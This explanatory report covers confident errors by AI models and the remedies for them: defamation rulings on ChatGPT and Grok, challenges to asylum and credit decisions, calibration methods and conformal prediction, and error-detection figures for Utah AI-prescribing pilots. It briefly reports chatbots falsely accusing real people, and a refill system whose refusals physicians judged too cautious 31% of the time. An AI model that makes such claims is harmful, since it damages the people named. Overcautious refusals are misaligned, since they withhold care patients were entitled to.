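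In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT generated a false claim that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon established that the claim was false and did not publish it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

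In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI. Its chatbot, Grok, had falsely claimed in a public post that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign group. The court held xAI responsible for the claim.

The rulings are less contradictory than they look, because Campact wanted to stop a public statement, while Walters wanted damages for a private one that its only reader had not believed. MacIsaac could have pointed to a reader who believed the false claim and to a cancelled concert, so the ruling against Walters is weak evidence of how MacIsaac's case would have ended.

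Defamation law cannot help someone who never finds out about the statement. If a chatbot tells an employer that an applicant has been to prison, the applicant may learn only that somebody else got the job. An applicant who does find out may still have a claim even though the employer made the decision, since false statements often do harm by changing what other people decide. But the applicant would have to connect the rejection to the statement, and the employer could reply that another candidate was better. Predictions are even harder to sue over, because "he is likely to steal" may count as an opinion, unlike "he has been convicted of theft", which is either true or false.

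### Challenging the decision without seeing the model's output

A person can sometimes challenge a decision effectively without knowing that a model was used. The Home Office gives written reasons when it refuses an asylum claim, and most people can appeal to a tribunal. If the reasons state that a man never mentioned his brother's death, he can point to the place in the transcript where he did, whether the caseworker or the summarisation tool, ACS, missed it. He would find the omission harder to spot if the letter did not discuss his brother.

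A successful appeal would correct the decision, but the faulty summary might go unnoticed. The inspector found that the Home Office had been unable to report appeal results to its decision-making units since changing its casework system. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Without those results, a unit could not have known if tribunals were repeatedly finding facts that its summaries had omitted.

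Job applicants and borrowers often have less information, because a rejection may come with few reasons or none. They can ask in writing whether a model scored, ranked or summarised their file, and request its output and the data it used. If the output contains a factual error, they can demand a correction. If it is a summary, they can compare it with the original documents. If it is a score, they can check the recorded facts and ask for a new decision by someone who has not seen the score.

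## Ways to reduce confident errors and their limits

A successful challenge corrects one decision after the fact, while technical remedies try to prevent the error by changing the model's score, the form of its answer or who handles which case. Some remedies need access to the model's internals. Zhao and colleagues, for example, weakened the components that inflate a model's ratings. Others take almost no effort, such as asking the model for a number instead of a multiple-choice letter, which improved some models' scores on census records.

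An institution has to measure a model's calibration before it can tell whether it needs these methods, and developers rarely provide that measurement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes a measure of calibration. To measure it on most of those benchmarks, developers would only need to ask the model for its confidence in each answer, because they already record which answers are right.

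### Correcting the scores

If a model ranks people well but puts its scores on the wrong scale, an institution can correct them using people whose outcomes it already knows. A common method is Platt scaling. It works on the log-odds of a score p, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The corrected score p′ satisfies

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The slope b stretches scores away from 0.5 or pulls them towards it, and the intercept a raises or lowers them all. An analyst chooses the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable, then checks the adjusted scores against outcomes for other people.

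Suppose a lender finds a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or a corrected score of 0.75. A score of 0.6 falls only to 0.55. The intercept corrects scores that are too high for everyone, a problem Ren and colleagues often found across their 31 datasets. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.25, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.4.

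A related method, temperature scaling, changes only the spread of the scores. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) applied it to a model trained to read reports of medical trials and judge whether a treatment had raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Li fitted the correction on 654 questions, and it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.037 to 0.017 on 1,218 others.

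Platt scaling with a positive slope never changes the order of the scores, so AUC stays the same. For GPT-4o's credit scores, which ranked borrowers no better than chance, the best correction would give nearly everyone the base rate. A single correction also can't close a gap between groups, because two people with the same score before it still have the same score after it.

The correction works only for a population like the one used to fit it. If a lender fits it in a good year and a recession follows, the corrected scores will again overstate applicants' chances of repaying. The lender also knows outcomes only for the people it accepted, so it cannot check the correction on the kind of applicant it used to refuse. If the supplier updates the model, the old slope and intercept may no longer fit.

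### Asking the same question several times

When token probabilities are hidden, users can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. This exposes guesses that change between attempts, but not errors that the model repeats, such as those DeepSeek-R1 made on some of the misleading clinical cases.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is an especially unreliable measure of confidence for predictions about the future. For example, a model may correctly estimate that a borrower has a 60% chance of repaying. If asked ten times whether she will repay, it may still answer yes every time, because yes is the better guess. The answers agree completely, but the confidence should be 60%. Agreement measures how much the model's answers vary, which may have little to do with how much outcomes vary among similar people.

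Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to state in a single reply the confidence that repeated sampling would give. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli converted the number of right answers to each question into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model on examples that paired an answer with its target.

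Cacioli's preregistered plan failed. The AUC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy from 57% to 50%. The plan kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples had a high confidence target, and the model learned to state high confidence every time.

In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions. The AUC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities. But the model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% on almost every question. It was right on 77% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence and 22% of those it gave with 5%. Recalibration could lower the 95% to 77%, but it would not restore the model's accuracy, which was still only 50%.

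The method also requires knowing the correct answers, because it counts how many the model gets right. A user who samples a model sees only whether its answers match each other. An employer who wanted to train a model this way would first need to know the outcomes of a large number of past applicants.

### A list of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the model has not seen in training. For each, it calculates how badly the model did on the true diagnosis:

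misfit = 1 − probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.

The hospital sorts the 99 misfits and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.85. For a new patient, the hospital lists every diagnosis with a misfit of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives pneumonia 0.70, a blood clot in the lung 0.20 and heart failure 0.06, the list contains pneumonia and the clot.

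This works because the new patient is one of 100 people from the same population, and is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that her misfit is among the 90 smallest is therefore at least 90%. In symbols, with C(x) for the list given to a person with record x, and α for the tolerated share of misses,

P(true answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly overconfident, though a worse model generally needs longer lists. But the guarantee is an average over the population. If 90 of 100 patients have common diseases that are always on the list and ten have rare ones that never are, the hospital still achieves 90% coverage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Procedure* that exact coverage for every individual is impossible without strong assumptions. For a question with two answers, such as whether a borrower will repay, a list that contains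 both amounts to "I don't know".

Earlier randomised trials by Cresswell and colleagues suggest that trying to make the lists fairer by setting a separate threshold for each group, so that each gets its 90%, can make them less fair. Participants classified photographs, biographies or voice recordings with the help of such lists. The table shows how much more the lists improved the odds of a right answer for the group they helped most than for the group they helped least. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models in place of people.

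| Task | People, one threshold | People, threshold per group | Language model, one threshold | Language model, threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Occupation from a biography | 12% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Emotion from a voice recording | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The language models reproduced the direction of the difference on all three tasks but not its size, so they are a rough substitute for people. Liu and colleagues then used the models to compare five ways of building the lists, and added a fourth task, predicting income brackets from census records. On every task, methods tended to spread the benefit more equally when they came closer to equal list lengths, and less equally when they came closer to equal coverage. Each trend is based on only five methods.

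A likely reason is that a group the model predicts less accurately needs longer lists to reach 90%, and longer lists are less helpful. On the income task, the average list already held more than five brackets, and using separate thresholds for racial groups raised the average to about seven. But if lists are equally long for every group, they will omit the true answer more often for the group the model predicts less accurately. A doctor who treats the list as complete could then miss more diagnoses in that group. Which method is fairer depends partly on whether readers use the list as a suggestion or rule out everything that isn't on it.

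### Letting a conventional model compute the risk

Language models are good at reading notes, but conventional algorithms trained on known outcomes are usually better at estimating risks. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) combines the two to diagnose appendicitis in children. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a description of the child and fills in a form with facts such as temperature, blood counts and the width of the appendix on an ultrasound scan. Fixed rules then delete impossible values, such as a temperature of 50°C. XGBoost, a conventional algorithm trained on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, then calculates the risk of appendicitis.

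The researchers tested the system on 202 other children from Regensburg and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf, and asked language models to diagnose the same children directly.

| Who made the diagnosis | Regensburg: missed (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
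| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |

At Regensburg, the combined system missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms than Llama 3.1 8B did alone, even though it used the same model to read the notes. At Düsseldorf, it missed far fewer cases but wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 43 of the 71 children without it. Its accuracy was 81%, compared with 76% for diagnosing appendicitis in every child. The language models gave only a yes or no, so the Düsseldorf figures don't show whether the combined system was better at distinguishing children with appendicitis from those without it, or just diagnosed it more often.

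The system's risk scores were miscalibrated. At Regensburg it ranked the children almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.982, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.167. At Düsseldorf the AUC was 0.804 and the ECE 0.096. Bateni and Abdolali fitted a slope and an intercept to correct the scores at each hospital, and the fitted values show that a correction from one hospital can be badly wrong at another.

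| | Slope | Intercept | A score of 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regensburg | 1.113 | −2.936 | 0.38 |
| Düsseldorf | 0.513 | −0.060 | 0.74 |

A Düsseldorf doctor who used Regensburg's correction would see a risk of 0.38 for a child whose risk was about 0.74. Part of the difference probably arises because appendicitis was more common among the Düsseldorf children (76%) than among those at Regensburg (43%). With its own correction, each hospital's expected calibration error fell below 0.04, but the researchers fitted and tested the corrections on the same children, which makes the corrections look better than they would on new children.

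Other features of the test also make the system look better than it is. A language model wrote the descriptions from tables of data, so they lacked the abbreviations and contradictions of real notes. The form included the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. The rules can catch an impossible temperature, but not a plausible one that the model has copied wrongly. Still, unlike with a chatbot's percentage, a doctor can check the extracted facts against the notes and knows that the risk estimate is based on children treated at Regensburg.

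In *CURA* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues give a language model a more direct role in the prediction but train it on outcomes. They start with a small medical model, such as BioGPT, and train it on hospital notes to predict events such as death within 30 days of discharge. The trained model turns each note into a list of numbers, which several small classifiers use to estimate the patient's risk. Two additions to the training discourage overconfidence. One penalises confident mistakes about individual patients. The other uses patients with similar notes as a reference class and pulls each patient's score towards the share of them who had the outcome, most strongly where their outcomes were mixed. For example, if three of the ten most similar patients died, it pulls the score towards 0.3.

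On records from one hospital, the method improved the Brier score on all five outcomes tested without making the ranking worse. For three of them, the published base rates let readers compare the method with giving every patient the same score.

| Outcome | Base rate | Brier score, ordinary training | Brier score, CURA | Brier score, base rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
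| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Discharge within 12 hours of admission | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

CURA halved the first score, but its probabilities were still worse than predicting the base rate for everyone, probably because the training gave extra weight to the rare outcomes, which pushes predicted probabilities up. The ranking was good for both kinds of death, with an AUC of about 0.89, so recalibration might correct much of the error.

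CURA also had the lowest rate of confident false reassurance on four of the five outcomes, partly because it was nearly certain about fewer patients. A fairer comparison has each method handle the same share of patients, starting with those it is surest about. In that comparison, CURA missed fewer deaths within 7 days than the other methods over most of the range of shares.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

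That comparison is a form of abstention. Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of cases the model decides, in exchange for a lower error rate among those cases. Li's trial-reading model is the most favourable example of this trade-off.

| Answers accepted | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
| Most confident 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

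The 243 answers outside the top 80% contained 64 errors, so a reviewer who checked a fifth of the answers could have caught almost three quarters of the mistakes. But each of these questions is answered in an article that the model can read, while a loan file doesn't contain the answer to whether the borrower will repay. If most applicants have between a 0.5 and a 0.9 chance of repaying, no model can decide most cases with an error rate of 2.6%, and a model that reported its uncertainty accurately would pass nearly all of them to a reviewer.

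Passing cases on helps only if the next reviewer is more accurate on the cases it receives. When Li sent the least confident 10% of answers to a larger model that was less accurate on this task, overall accuracy rose from 92.7% to 93.4%. Sending half of them lowered it to 87.7%. A tired caseworker, or a recruiter who has only the same CV, may be no more accurate than the original model. A system can also warn the reviewer instead of handing over the case, as with the traffic-light warnings that helped physicians notice planted errors. Abstention may make people with unusual records wait longer than others for a decision.

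### What 100 or 500 patients can reveal

Another approach is to have people check everything at first and relax the checks as the system proves reliable. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The system uses photographs of the patient's face and answers about their health. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't cover severe acne.

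For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. At that rate, they could still disagree about nearly 20 patients in 500.

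Numbers like these are enough to expose a common error but not a rare one. If an error affects a share e of patients, the chance of seeing it at least once among n patients is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| How often the error occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

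Reviewers would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 error at least once. If n cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A first stage of 100 cases with no errors would therefore be consistent with an error rate of 3%, and 500 such cases with a rate of 0.6%. These rates may be acceptable for a cream that might irritate the skin, but much less so for a drug that could kill.

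These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A physician who sees the same photograph and answers that the system used may miss whatever they leave out, and one who sees the recommendation first may accept it too readily. Agreement with the system is also hard to interpret. In another Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first disagreed, and at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. The second review could only raise the figure, because it excluded renewals that the first physician had approved.

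The reviewers also thought that 31% of the system's refusals to renew were too cautious, and the company said it could adjust the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but the count of clean cases would have to start again because the earlier reviews covered the system before the change.

In a third pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000 before monthly sampling begins. The first stage allows at most four disagreements. A system that physicians would overrule 3% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of passing it, which makes the larger second stage important.

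Checking only a sample of a system's outputs leaves most errors unseen. If a system makes ten serious errors in 10,000 prescriptions and physicians check a random tenth, they will find one error on average and have a 35% chance of finding none. They would find more by checking the cases with the lowest confidence, if confidence is a useful guide to accuracy. But that would miss the confident errors, so some of the checks have to be a random sample of high-confidence cases.
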